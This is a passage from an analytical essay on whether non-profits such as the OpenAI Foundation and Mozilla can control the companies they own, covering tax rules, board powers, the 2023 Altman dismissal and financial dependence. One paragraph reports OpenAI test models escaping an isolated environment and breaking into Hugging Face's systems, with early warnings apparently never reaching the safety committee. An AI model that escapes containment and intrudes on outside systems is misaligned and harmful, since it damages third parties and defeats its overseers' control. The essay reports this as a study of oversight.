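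If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it could hardly keep its present position in the company. Its 26% of the shares is already above the 20% limit. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) also describes a special share that gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the board. Its voting power may therefore be far higher than 26%, and selling ordinary shares might not be enough to comply. The limit exempts businesses that directly serve a foundation's charitable purpose. The Foundation could argue that the company's business does so, but it would risk losing control if that argument failed.

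The special share may also have changed how the law would treat a royalty. In its 2024 return, OpenAI answered "No" when asked whether it had a controlled entity under section 512(b)(13), although it wrote of its control elsewhere in the return. Both statements can be true of a partnership, because the tax test for control depends on rights to profits and capital, not on who governs. The company is now a corporation, and for a corporation votes count towards control. If it ever paid the Foundation a royalty, the Foundation might well owe tax on it.

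### Mozilla's dispute with the IRS

Uncertainty about these categories can be expensive, as Mozilla's dispute shows. In 2004 the Mozilla Foundation received $4.4 million from search companies, 76% of its revenue, and paid no tax on the payments. According to The Register's *Firefox millions* (2008), the Foundation argued at the time that the arrangement helped to distribute the browser. In 2005 it moved several search contracts into its new taxable subsidiary.

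The Foundation later argued that its search income from 2004 and 2005 was royalties. But Google was paying for a search box that sent it users, which looks at least partly like buying advertising. Mozilla Foundation's *2006 audited financial statement*, which covers the Foundation and its subsidiary together, labelled $50.5 million of search income in 2005 and $61.5 million in 2006 as royalties. It also recorded a $14 million liability in case the tax authority disagreed.

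The IRS opened an audit of the Mozilla Foundation in 2008. The dispute was about whether Google's payments were royalties at all. Section 512(b)(13) was not the issue, because Google was an outside company. The Foundation's status was also in question because Google had supplied $66 million of Mozilla's $75 million in revenue in 2007. The Foundation acknowledged that less than a third of its support came from the public, and relied on a more flexible test that requires at least 10%. It expected to owe only about $100,000 in tax if it lost that argument, so the royalty question was a much larger risk.

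Mozilla and the IRS settled in 2012. In *Mozilla Foundation IRS audit now closed*, Baker (2012), the Foundation's chair, announced that it had paid $1.5 million and could use $15 million it had held in reserve. She called this "a very positive result". The payment was a tenth of the reserve, which suggests that the IRS did not consider its case overwhelming, but a settlement does not establish whether search payments are royalties. Mozilla had to hold the money in reserve for years, including four years of audit. A small laboratory might not be able to afford that, even if it expected to win.

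### The English trading company

In England, a charity can keep full control of a company and still receive its profits free of tax. The usual arrangement is a wholly owned trading company that runs the charity's shops or sells its services, then donates its profits to the charity. The company deducts the donation from its taxable profit, and the charity pays no tax on it. At the United Kingdom's main rate of 25%, a company with a £10 million profit would owe £2.5 million, but it owes nothing if it donates the whole profit.

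American law allows this only on a smaller scale, because a company can generally deduct gifts only up to a tenth of its taxable income. If the company in the earlier example gave its parent $4 million, it could deduct at most $1 million and would still owe about $1.9 million in tax. The conflict between control and low tax therefore comes partly from the limit Congress chose to set. A British non-profit with a wholly owned company has no comparable tax reason to give up its majority.

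However, the English arrangement suits a charity shop better than an AI company. A company that donates all its profits cannot spend them on computing or research, and one that makes losses has no profits to donate. Outside investors would also object, because if they owned 60% of the company, a donation of the full £10 million would cost them the £4.5 million they could have received as dividends after tax.

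## Whether the non-profit can control the company

American tax law makes control expensive, so a non-profit should check which powers it would get. "Control" can mean at least five powers, and a contract can grant any of them without the others.

### Shares, directors, vetoes, information and the licence

Shares usually carry votes, but a company can create several classes of shares with different rights. Harbour Health's charter could give Harbour Lab a special class with the sole right to elect the directors. The lab could then sell its ordinary shares until it held 5% of the company and still choose the whole board.

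The right to appoint directors gives the non-profit much less control without the right to remove them, because a director with a three-year term can ignore the non-profit until the term ends. Even with both rights, the non-profit would not run the company, because the directors choose a chief executive, who makes most of the decisions.

A veto lets its holder stop a particular decision, such as a sale of the company, but not start anything. Outsiders can have vetoes too. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2025, yet it could block the restructuring. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, Microsoft agreed to the restructuring in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion.

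The non-profit needs information about the company to use any of these powers. Suppose Harbour Lab owned 80% of the company and appointed all five directors, who met four times a year and read a summary from the chief executive. The model misreads 2% of scans until an update raises the error rate to 9% on one manufacturer's scanners, which produce a tenth of the scans. The overall error rate rises only to 2.7%, which is under the board's limit of 3%. The summary gives only the overall rate, so the lab doesn't know about the problem and has no reason to use its power to dismiss those responsible.

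A lab that still owns the model can also threaten to withdraw the licence, even if it has no seats on the board. The threat weakens as the company's own versions replace the original.

### The argument for legal control

The argument that legal control protects a non-profit's mission assumes that the board has the power to stop the company, learns of a problem in time, is willing to act, and can act without destroying what it is trying to protect. If each of these four assumptions had an independent 80% chance of holding in a crisis, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

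OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 is the best available test of the non-profit's control. Six people sat on its board: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power* describes bylaws that let a majority remove any director at any time, without notice or cause. Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority. Fortune (2023) reports that Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting. His colleagues also removed him from the board, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft and the other investors had no vote, so the board had the power to dismiss Altman without their agreement.

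Whether the board was well informed is less clear. In a statement quoted by Fan and Nguyen, it accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and said that this had hindered its work. In effect, the board was saying that it had not been well informed. It gave no examples at the time, though Toner said the next year that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI's summary, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety. The episode therefore shows how the board's powers worked, but not how it would have handled a dangerous model.

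Of the four directors willing to act, the three outsiders held no shares in the company. The fourth, Sutskever, worked there. He changed sides within three days and signed a letter calling on the board to resign.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed that letter, threatening to move to Microsoft unless Altman and Brockman returned. Employees who threaten to resign usually take a financial risk, but Microsoft removed most of it by offering to hire them and make up their losses. Its licence would also have let them continue much the same work.

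The staff had another financial reason to want Altman back. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. His dismissal put the sale in doubt. An employee with $2 million of shares at that price could have lost most of it if the staff had left. Some of the staff no doubt also admired Altman or distrusted a board that wouldn't explain itself, and the letter doesn't show which of these motives led people to sign.

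Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune, but the board replaced her. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal. D'Angelo was the only old director who remained, and the new directors included Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software firm Salesforce. *Non-profit motives*, an article written just afterwards, judged that a structure designed to resist investors now seemed unworkable.

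That judgement may be too strong, because the board handled the dismissal badly. It had no lasting successor ready and had not prepared Microsoft or the staff. Witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed bad legal advice, but experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. A better-prepared board might have kept more of its staff, but Microsoft would still have had the money to hire them and a licence to the technology.

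The board also used the most drastic power it had. If it had instead delayed one model's release by a month, few employees would have had a reason to leave. A non-profit therefore needs smaller powers that it can use without driving employees away.

### The terms of October 2025

Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected to the first plan. The final terms appear in a Delaware statement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) adds details from the company's certificate of incorporation.

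| Power | What the OpenAI Foundation has | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 26% at closing | New share issues can reduce the percentage |
| Appointing directors | Sole right to appoint the company's directors | Lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N |
| Removing directors | Can remove them by a vote of its own board | Other shareholders can also remove some |
| Vetoes | Can block a sale of the company, a change of mission or a cut in its own rights | No general veto over budgets, products or lobbying |
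| Safety decisions | Its committee can require precautions or halt a release | The exact scope is unpublished |
| Information | The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings and gets the directors' papers | Managers may not tell the directors everything |
| Withdrawing the licence | Nothing in the published terms | The company holds the technology |

Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they could use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. That would be difficult because, if each ordinary share carries one vote, they would need the votes of about 90% of the 74% of shares they own, including Microsoft's. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacements.

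The rule for dismissing the chief executive may matter more. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which cites an expert witness for Elon Musk, dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, whereas a simple majority of the non-profit's board used to be enough. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors appear to sit on the company's board, and Altman, the chief executive, is the only employee among them. If the company has no other directors, six of the remaining eight must vote to dismiss him, so three can block it.

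Yet the 2023 dismissal would have passed under this rule. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all employees, so only the three outsiders would have voted, and all of them wanted to dismiss Altman. A majority of the Foundation's board could also overcome a blocking minority on the company's board by replacing the directors who formed it. That would take longer, which would give staff and investors more time to organise.

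The safety terms are closer to the smaller powers that the board had no good way to use in 2023. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract was to give it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The company's directors must consider only the mission on these questions. But the committee's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't tell whether, say, a military contract counts as a safety decision.

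The company must also have the same mission as the Foundation, but this adds little unless somebody enforces it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes similar promises to benefit humanity from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, neither of which has a non-profit parent.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supposed to supervise themselves. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is barred from the company's board, and the terms required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least one other director who was not on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, given by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

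Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. The board decides who qualifies. Three of its committees, including the pay committee, may contain only independent directors. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a reduction in its own rights, so that the attorney general has time to decide whether to act.

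### Whether control is real or nominal

The first argument that the terms preserved control is that the plan they replaced would have given the Foundation no more say than any minority shareholder. The Delaware Department of Justice argues that the commitments secure the "ongoing primacy" of the safety mission. OpenAI (2025) had defended itself similarly in a letter to California's attorney general that May, writing that it was and would remain fully compliant with its legal obligations.

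There is also some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the 2026 trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the transcript.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen took the opposite view when the restructuring was announced. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because nobody could point to a case where it had made the company follow its values. Experts interviewed for CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also saw many ways the company could end up in charge.

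Kolter's testimony is hard to reconcile with the word "illusory". But OpenAI has not disclosed how long the two delays lasted or what they cost. A company may accept a two-week delay and still fight one that would let a competitor get a year ahead.

Not For Private Gain makes a more careful version of the criticism. It accepts that the committee's powers are important, but argues that the right to appoint directors means little if the people using it are loyal mainly to the company. The right would then mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the non-profit partly to fend off a takeover by Musk. Such rights could both protect the mission and block a takeover, so this does not prove that the directors wanted them for the wrong reason. But it does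 mean that outsiders can't infer much about the mission from the Foundation's control of the votes.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, concludes that the Foundation met the minimum requirements for control but not their intent, because nine of its eleven directors still have duties to both the Foundation and the company.

The worst problem so far has been with information. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to realise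 its own models were responsible.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If managers did not recognise the danger, Kolter's right to attend board meetings would not have helped him, because he would have heard only what the directors heard. Like Harbour Lab with its average error rate, the committee would then have had no reason to use its power to stop the tests.

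More staff could help the committee oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that the Foundation had anyone assigned to that work. Under the California terms, the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what free support it reasonably needs from the company, so it could ask for engineers to monitor the tests and report directly to the committee. But Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", so he may not ask for much.

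Christiano's appointment makes the committee more likely to act. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI at roughly 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the problem, but wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify. Outsiders cannot yet verify the delays, which have not been published.

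On this evidence, the Foundation has real power over individual releases but much weaker control over the rest of the business. Even its power over releases depends on what the company notices and reports to the Foundation.

### The planned share listing

OpenAI had not listed its shares on a stock exchange by early December 2026. In June it filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nubank's chief executive, David Vélez, and BNY's, Robin Vince, joined OpenAI's boards in July.

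Altman then slowed the plan. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in September he called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) notes that the delay came as fears about AI safety were growing. Money may also be part of the reason. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that investors' interest in a private funding round fell short. OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It had raised about $11 billion by 2 December, according to *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026).

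A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, which lasts as long as it holds its Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can give up those shares, but investors or their bankers could press it to do so, as earlier investors pressed OpenAI to remove the profit caps. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the right to appoint directors and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing.

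Outsiders would learn more if the company listed its shares, because American companies that sell shares to the public must publish their charter, bylaws and most important contracts. Those contracts might include the Foundation's warrant and its support agreement with the company.

The pressure on the committee would probably also grow. If it halted a major release of a company worth $1.25 trillion and the shares fell by 8%, shareholders would lose $100 billion in a day, and the reason would be public knowledge. Employees could sell their shares on the market instead of relying on occasional sales like the one in 2023, but they would also see their own savings fall whenever a safety decision lowered the share price.

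A stock market listing would make it easier for shareholders to sue. Under Delaware law, shareholders who want to enforce a PBC's duty to balance profit with its public benefit must normally hold 2% of the shares, worth $25 billion at that valuation. Once the company is listed, $2 million of shares is enough. Shareholders could sue because they want more caution or because they want more profit. The rule that safety decisions must consider only the mission should protect the committee from lawsuits seeking more profit, if a court agrees that the decision was about safety.

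### Apollo's mission directors

A company without a non-profit parent can put people with a duty to the mission on its own board. When Apollo Research became a PBC in January 2026, it reserved the third of its three board seats for an independent "mission director", whose mandate allows them to put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will also reserve the sixth seat if the board grows to that size. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about AI.

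A mission director is better placed than a distant parent organisation to learn of problems, and doesn't rely on a separate committee to report them. Independence from the funders should also make it easier to object. But one director out of three, or two out of six, can't outvote the others. Apollo has not published any veto right for mission directors, or said in its announcement who appoints or removes them. If the other directors have that power, they can replace a mission director who objects too often.

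The mandate is also weaker in one respect than OpenAI's safety rule, because it allows Apollo's mission directors to put the mission first, while OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions. Apollo's other directors have no such mandate, though as directors of a PBC they must still weigh its public benefit.

Kokotajlo could resign publicly, which might hurt a company that sells safety research more than it would hurt most businesses. That is a serious threat, but he could carry it out only once. Apollo said it was still working on other governance mechanisms. If the mission directors had a veto over a short list of decisions, such as selling the company or abandoning its safety research, they could use it repeatedly. An outside body would then have to appoint those directors, because a veto is of little use if the people it restrains can choose who holds it.

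## When the non-profit depends on the company's money

A non-profit that relies on a company's money to run its programmes may be reluctant to limit the company, even when it has strong powers to do so and its mission calls for it. Its directors know that limits on the company could reduce the non-profit's own funding.

Suppose Harbour Lab spends $2.5 million a year on research. Harbour Health supplies $2 million of this, half in royalties and half under its funding commitment. Donors give the other $500,000, and the lab has $500,000 in savings. The directors learn that the X-ray model makes dangerous errors and consider stopping sales for six months. That would cost the lab $500,000 in royalties, as much as it has in savings.

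Suppose instead that donors pay for all of the lab's research, and the lab also owns $20 million of shares it doesn't expect to sell for years. If the suspension lowers the share price by 5%, the lab loses $1 million. This is twice the loss of royalties in the other case, but the lab doesn't have to cancel a project or dismiss anyone.

The lab that receives royalties depends on the company for its yearly income, while the lab that holds shares depends on it for its wealth. These two kinds of dependence put different pressures on directors, although people who make the argument often treat them as the same problem.

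### How well each step holds

Whether programmes rely on the company depends on how long the non-profit could last without the company's money. A rough estimate, in years, is the non-profit's savings divided by the yearly gap between its spending and its income from other sources. The royalty-funded lab has savings of $500,000 and a yearly gap of $2 million, so it could last three months. In a longer dispute, the company could win by waiting for the lab to run out of money.

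Limits on the company reduce the non-profit's income less often than one might expect. A royalty on sales doesn't fall when the company hires more safety staff, and a limit that prevents a scandal may protect the non-profit's income. Whether the non-profit can prevent a loss depends on its cause. A company with discretion over its payments can cut them to punish the non-profit for interfering. A non-profit that owns the whole company has little to fear from this, since it can replace the directors, but it can't make customers buy a product that it has restricted.

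Directors will usually know that a limit costs money, but they may not know how much. The estimate normally comes from the company's managers, who have a reason to exaggerate it. If a delay would cost the non-profit $1 million but the managers tell its board $5 million, the directors will hesitate more than the non-profit's dependence on the company's money justifies.

The last step is the hardest to test, because a limit that nobody proposed leaves no record. A charity's directors may also care more about its mission than its budget. Some hesitation is reasonable, because the money the non-profit loses would have paid for useful work. Hesitation becomes a problem when directors can picture the researchers they would have to dismiss much more clearly than the patients the product might harm.

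### Mozilla, its company and Google

The Mozilla Foundation has relied on money from its company for two decades. Muhlheim and Plohman report in *Financing an Open Internet* that the foundation received $18.6 million in royalties from the Mozilla Corporation and other Mozilla entities in 2023, compared with $7.8 million in donations and grants. It spent $26 million that year on its main programmes, which included fellowships, campaigns and research. Donations and grants would have covered less than a third of that spending.

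The Foundation also received money other than royalties from the company. The Libre News, a small independent site, found total revenue of $64 million in the Foundation's 2023 tax return. About $35 million of that was investment income, which the site reads as mostly dividends from the Corporation. If nearly all of it was such dividends, the Foundation got roughly five-sixths of its revenue from companies it owns.

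The Foundation didn't need all of that money at once, since its expenses were $39 million. Without payments from its companies, it would have had about $10 million of income, leaving a gap of about $29 million. Its total assets were $124 million, enough to fill the gap for about four years if it could have turned them all into cash. This is much longer than Harbour Lab's three months, though some assets may have been hard to sell.

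The company earns most of its income from a different kind of royalty, which search companies pay to be the default search engine in Firefox. In 2024 the group had revenue of $680 million, of which $498 million was royalties, nearly all from search partners.

Google pays most of this. The encyclopedia article *Mozilla Corporation* gives the largest customer's share of revenue as 88% in 2019, 81% in 2022 and 86% in 2024. These seem to be shares of what customers paid, excluding investment income and donations, because 86% of the group's total revenue of $680 million in 2024 would be $585 million, more than all the royalties Mozilla received. If Google paid only search royalties, it supplied at most 73% of total revenue that year.

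Mozilla can't afford to lose much of this income. According to the same article, the group spent $588 million in 2024 and had a surplus of $92 million, which a 19% fall in royalties would have erased. Royalties fell from $527.6 million in 2021 to $510.4 million in 2022, according to the Mozilla Foundation's audited accounts, and to $498 million in 2024. Muhlheim and Plohman attribute the Corporation's weaker results in 2023 mainly to distribution deals that search partners didn't renew and to lower advertising income.

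So a decision about Google can affect the Foundation's grants. In August 2024, US federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine. The Justice Department then asked the court to ban such payments. Eric Muhlheim, Mozilla's chief financial officer, testified in May 2025 that a ban could put Firefox out of business.

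Based on 2024 figures, losing all royalties would have left the group with $182 million of revenue and $588 million of costs. The Corporation would have had no profits to pay dividends from. It could have kept paying for the trademarks only from savings, and a declining browser would have made them worth less. The Foundation would have lost most of its income because of a court case to which neither it nor the Corporation was a party.

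In September 2025 Mehta declined to ban the payments. He forbade exclusive contracts, and that December he limited default agreements to one year. Mozilla kept its main source of income, but Google can now reconsider the price every year. The Justice Department appealed early in 2026, so a ban was still possible.

The case is also some evidence on whether dependence changes behaviour. Mozilla exists to keep the internet open and competitive, yet it argued against a measure intended to weaken a monopoly. Google's money may explain this, but so may a concern for competition. Firefox is one of the few browsers that doesn't use an engine built by Google or Apple, so Google might have ended up stronger if a ban had killed Firefox. An independent Mozilla could sincerely have made the same argument, so we can't tell from the testimony which motive mattered.

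Mozilla has sometimes acted against Google's interests. It made Yahoo the default search engine for American users in 2014, though it returned to Google three years later. In 2019 Firefox began to block many advertisers' tracking cookies by default, including some of Google's. These examples suggest that a company can depend heavily on a customer and still act against its interests. They are weaker evidence of whether the Foundation would restrain the Corporation, because the Corporation made these choices.

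### The OpenAI Foundation's shares

The OpenAI Foundation has little of Mozilla's problem with yearly income, but a much larger problem with wealth. Its wealth grew from about $14 million to about $167 billion during 2025, nearly all of it in OpenAI shares or rights to them. According to the New York Times report quoted by Slashdot, this is more than the net assets of either Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. But Harvard spreads its money over many investments, whereas one bad year for OpenAI could remove a large part of the foundation's wealth.

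The OpenAI Foundation gave $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025% of its assets at the end of the year. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a short Chinese news item, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It has therefore approved enough grants to meet its target for the year from March 2026 early, but has not yet paid them all out.

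Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* doesn't explain where the cash comes from. The Foundation depends on confidence in OpenAI whether it sells shares or borrows against them.

Even so, the first step of the argument is weak in OpenAI's case. If the shares lost half their value, the Foundation would still have more than $80 billion, enough to give away $1 billion a year for eighty years. Its present programmes would be in danger only if OpenAI lost almost all its value, so a board that thought only about next year's grants should be much bolder than Mozilla's.

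The second step is stronger, because the sums are so large. If the Foundation's safety committee delayed an important model for six months and the company lost 5% of its value, the Foundation's $140.2 billion of shares would fall by $7 billion, which is seven years of grants at the current rate. A director could hesitate over this without being greedy, because the Foundation funds research on Alzheimer's disease and $7 billion could pay for a great deal of it. The director would be weighing one part of the mission against another, so the conflict of interest would feel like responsible judgement.

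A good answer to that director is that the Foundation gives away only about 0.6% of its assets a year, so the lost $7 billion would probably have stayed in shares for decades. Each additional dollar also does less good, because a foundation funds its best projects first. This answer is less convincing if the Foundation plans to spend tens of billions soon.

There is little evidence of how the directors behave in practice. The safety committee's two formal requests for delays show that it will sometimes accept a loss, but the size of that loss is undisclosed. Christiano's public warning on joining the committee was not timid, though he added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. But the Foundation lost little or nothing by his warning, and halting a release just before a large sale of shares would be a much harder test.

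When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the non-profit had few assets and made few grants. This one case can't show that the board was willing to act because the non-profit had little money, particularly as nearly everyone on that board has since been replaced.

The pressure may be worst when the company is already doing badly. In December 2026 EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. If the share price fell by a fifth, the Foundation's shares would lose $28 billion in value, more than its $25 billion programme for health and AI resilience. After such a loss, directors would find it harder to approve a delay that might cost several billion more. The company's managers would also be keener to release products quickly, so the need for caution might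 be greater.

### What the money can buy

The best reply to the argument is that a rich non-profit can pay for independence. The Foundation could hire fifty specialists to supervise the company, at $1 million each including equipment, for $50 million a year, or 0.03% of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that it gave the same amount to 163 American community organisations in October 2026. The non-profit could not have afforded such a team when it had $14 million, so in this respect the restructuring made good oversight easier. The Foundation had enough money to build a visible oversight team by September 2026 but chose not to.

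The Foundation can also pay for public goods, which benefit many people but are hard for any company to charge for. Taylor's plans include open collections of health data, better detection of disease outbreaks and research on AI's effects on children. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced work on AI forecasts for farmers with small plots. If these projects succeed, they may do more good than an independent non-profit with no money could. Anyone who objects to the Foundation's dependence on the company has to weigh that objection against the loss of these possible benefits.

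Taylor wrote that the Foundation would support independent testing of AI models and stronger industry standards. Funding the testing is more awkward than the other plans, because an outside group that used this money to test OpenAI's models would depend on a funder that stands to lose billions if the group finds a serious flaw.

The Foundation can reduce this problem through the terms of its grants. The community grants of October 2026 are unrestricted, and recipients are free to use other companies' AI tools or none. The Foundation could give testers the same freedom by paying five years of funding at the start and having a panel from outside OpenAI choose them. Testers would then have much less to fear from publishing unfavourable results, because they would already have the money.

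### Foundations that own Danish companies

Denmark has the most experience with non-profits that own large businesses. Foundations there control the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, along with many smaller companies. These foundations typically have most of their wealth in one company and could not easily replace it, so studying them could show whether dependence makes a board weak.

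In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2008. Earlier research had found such companies about as efficient as those with ordinary shareholders. This was surprising because a foundation's directors can't keep the profits, so they have no personal stake in how well the managers do.

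Hansmann and Thomsen suspected that the answer lay in how the foundations were organised. They combined several features into a measure called managerial distance, which is higher when the foundation's board is more separate from the people who run the company. For example, a foundation whose directors all sit on the company's board has less distance than one with its own directors. They found that companies with more distance performed better financially. Their explanation is that directors who are separate from the managers judge them more objectively, much as an owner would, while directors who help run the company have to judge their own decisions.

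The result could partly reflect reverse causation, since a successful company may give its foundation the money and the reason to appoint a separate board. Six years of data from one country can't rule that out entirely, although the result fits what most people would expect about judging one's own work.

A bigger obstacle to applying Hansmann and Thomsen's result to AI is that they measured financial performance, while the argument about dependence concerns a board's willingness to give some of it up. A well-separated board might dismiss a wasteful chief executive sooner and still refuse to delay a profitable product. Danish foundations' stated purposes also often include the company's long-term health, whereas OpenAI's non-profit has a mission that could require it to slow its company down. Many of the Danish companies were mature businesses that could finance themselves from their profits,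 but OpenAI still needs tens of billions of dollars from investors.

The foundations in the study generally depended on their companies, but the companies' performance varied with how separate the two boards were. Dependence alone therefore doesn't determine how a board behaves, and a non-profit that can't avoid depending on its company may still gain from having different people on the two boards.

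Novo Nordisk is the closest Danish parallel to OpenAI. Its foundation holds about 28% of the shares but roughly three-quarters of the votes. In 2025, after the share price fell steeply, the foundation wanted faster and wider changes to the company's board than the directors would accept. Seven directors left, including the chair, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company.

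A foundation with most of its wealth in one company was evidently able to confront that company's board, but it did so to restore growth. The same concern for its wealth might have made it slow to act against a product that sold well but harmed people. By making one person chair of both the foundation and the company, it also reduced the distance between them that Hansmann and Thomsen had found useful.

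### Making the non-profit less dependent

Savings are the simplest protection against losing yearly income. Harbour Lab needs only enough to outlast a dispute, and replacing the company's $2 million a year for eighteen months would take $3 million. If it could safely spend 4% of its savings each year, it would need $50 million to replace that income permanently, which is out of reach.

Mozilla's *Investing in a rebel alliance* puts the group's reserves at about $1.4 billion, with no debt, and its planned spending for 2026 at about $650 million. At that rate, it could keep going for a little over two years without income. Until late 2022, Mozilla kept its reserves only in safe investments that it could sell quickly, according to Muhlheim and Plohman. It has since aimed for returns above inflation while keeping enough cash for emergencies. After years of trying to sell other products, Mozilla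 made $64 million from subscriptions and advertising in 2023, slightly less than the $71 million it earned from its investments, according to The Libre News's reading of the accounts.

Most of these reserves can't have belonged directly to the Foundation, whose own assets were $124 million in 2023. It controls the companies that hold the rest, but those companies would need the money themselves if search income disappeared. A non-profit that wants savings to protect itself should keep them in its own accounts and not invest them in the company.

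The obvious remedy for a non-profit with concentrated wealth is to sell shares gradually. The OpenAI Foundation could do this and still appoint the directors, as long as it kept its Class N shares. If it sold half of its $140 billion of shares at today's price and put the money into investments that kept their value, $70 billion would no longer depend on the company's share price.

| OpenAI's share price afterwards | Foundation keeps every share | Foundation has sold half |
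|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | $70 billion | $105 billion |
| Stays the same | $140 billion | $140 billion |
| Triples | $420 billion | $280 billion |

The sale would also halve the Foundation's loss when caution lowers the share price. A delay that lowered the price by 5% would cost the Foundation $3.5 billion instead of $7 billion.

Selling this much would take years. At $14 billion a year, the Foundation would need five years to sell half, and it would compete for buyers with the company, whose own fundraising has fallen short. The Foundation could fix the dates and amounts well in advance and have an outside manager carry out the sales, to remove the temptation to withhold bad news before a sale.

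Another objection to selling is that, if AI advances very quickly, OpenAI's shares may rise sharply just when the world most needs money for protection against AI. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019) that a foundation may do well to invest in an industry whose harms it fights, because the shares pay most when the harms are greatest. In the tripling case, a foundation that had sold half its shares would have $140 billion less to spend.

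This is a good argument for an outside foundation with no influence over OpenAI. It is weaker for the Foundation, the one organisation that can halt OpenAI's releases, because holding the shares may make its directors less willing to halt them. Preventing a disaster would be worth more than having extra money to respond to one. Holding some shares is still reasonable, but they now make up close to 100% of the Foundation's assets, and probably no one starting with cash would choose to invest that much of it in OpenAI.

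Outside donors help small non-profits most. If Harbour Lab raised its donations from $500,000 to $1.5 million, its yearly gap would shrink from $2 million to $1 million, and the same savings would last twice as long. A non-profit needs many donors, because a single large one can create the same dependence as a company. Rich non-profits have more trouble attracting small donors, since few people will give $50 to an organisation with $167 billion, even if their gifts would make it more independent.

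Finally, a non-profit can limit how much of its income comes from business. Since 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, has sold fast and reliable access to Wikipedia's content through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service run by a company it owns. The customers include search engines and AI companies. The Foundation's board decided that this income should not exceed 30% of the Foundation's total revenue, and asked to hear in advance about contracts worth more than $250,000 a year.

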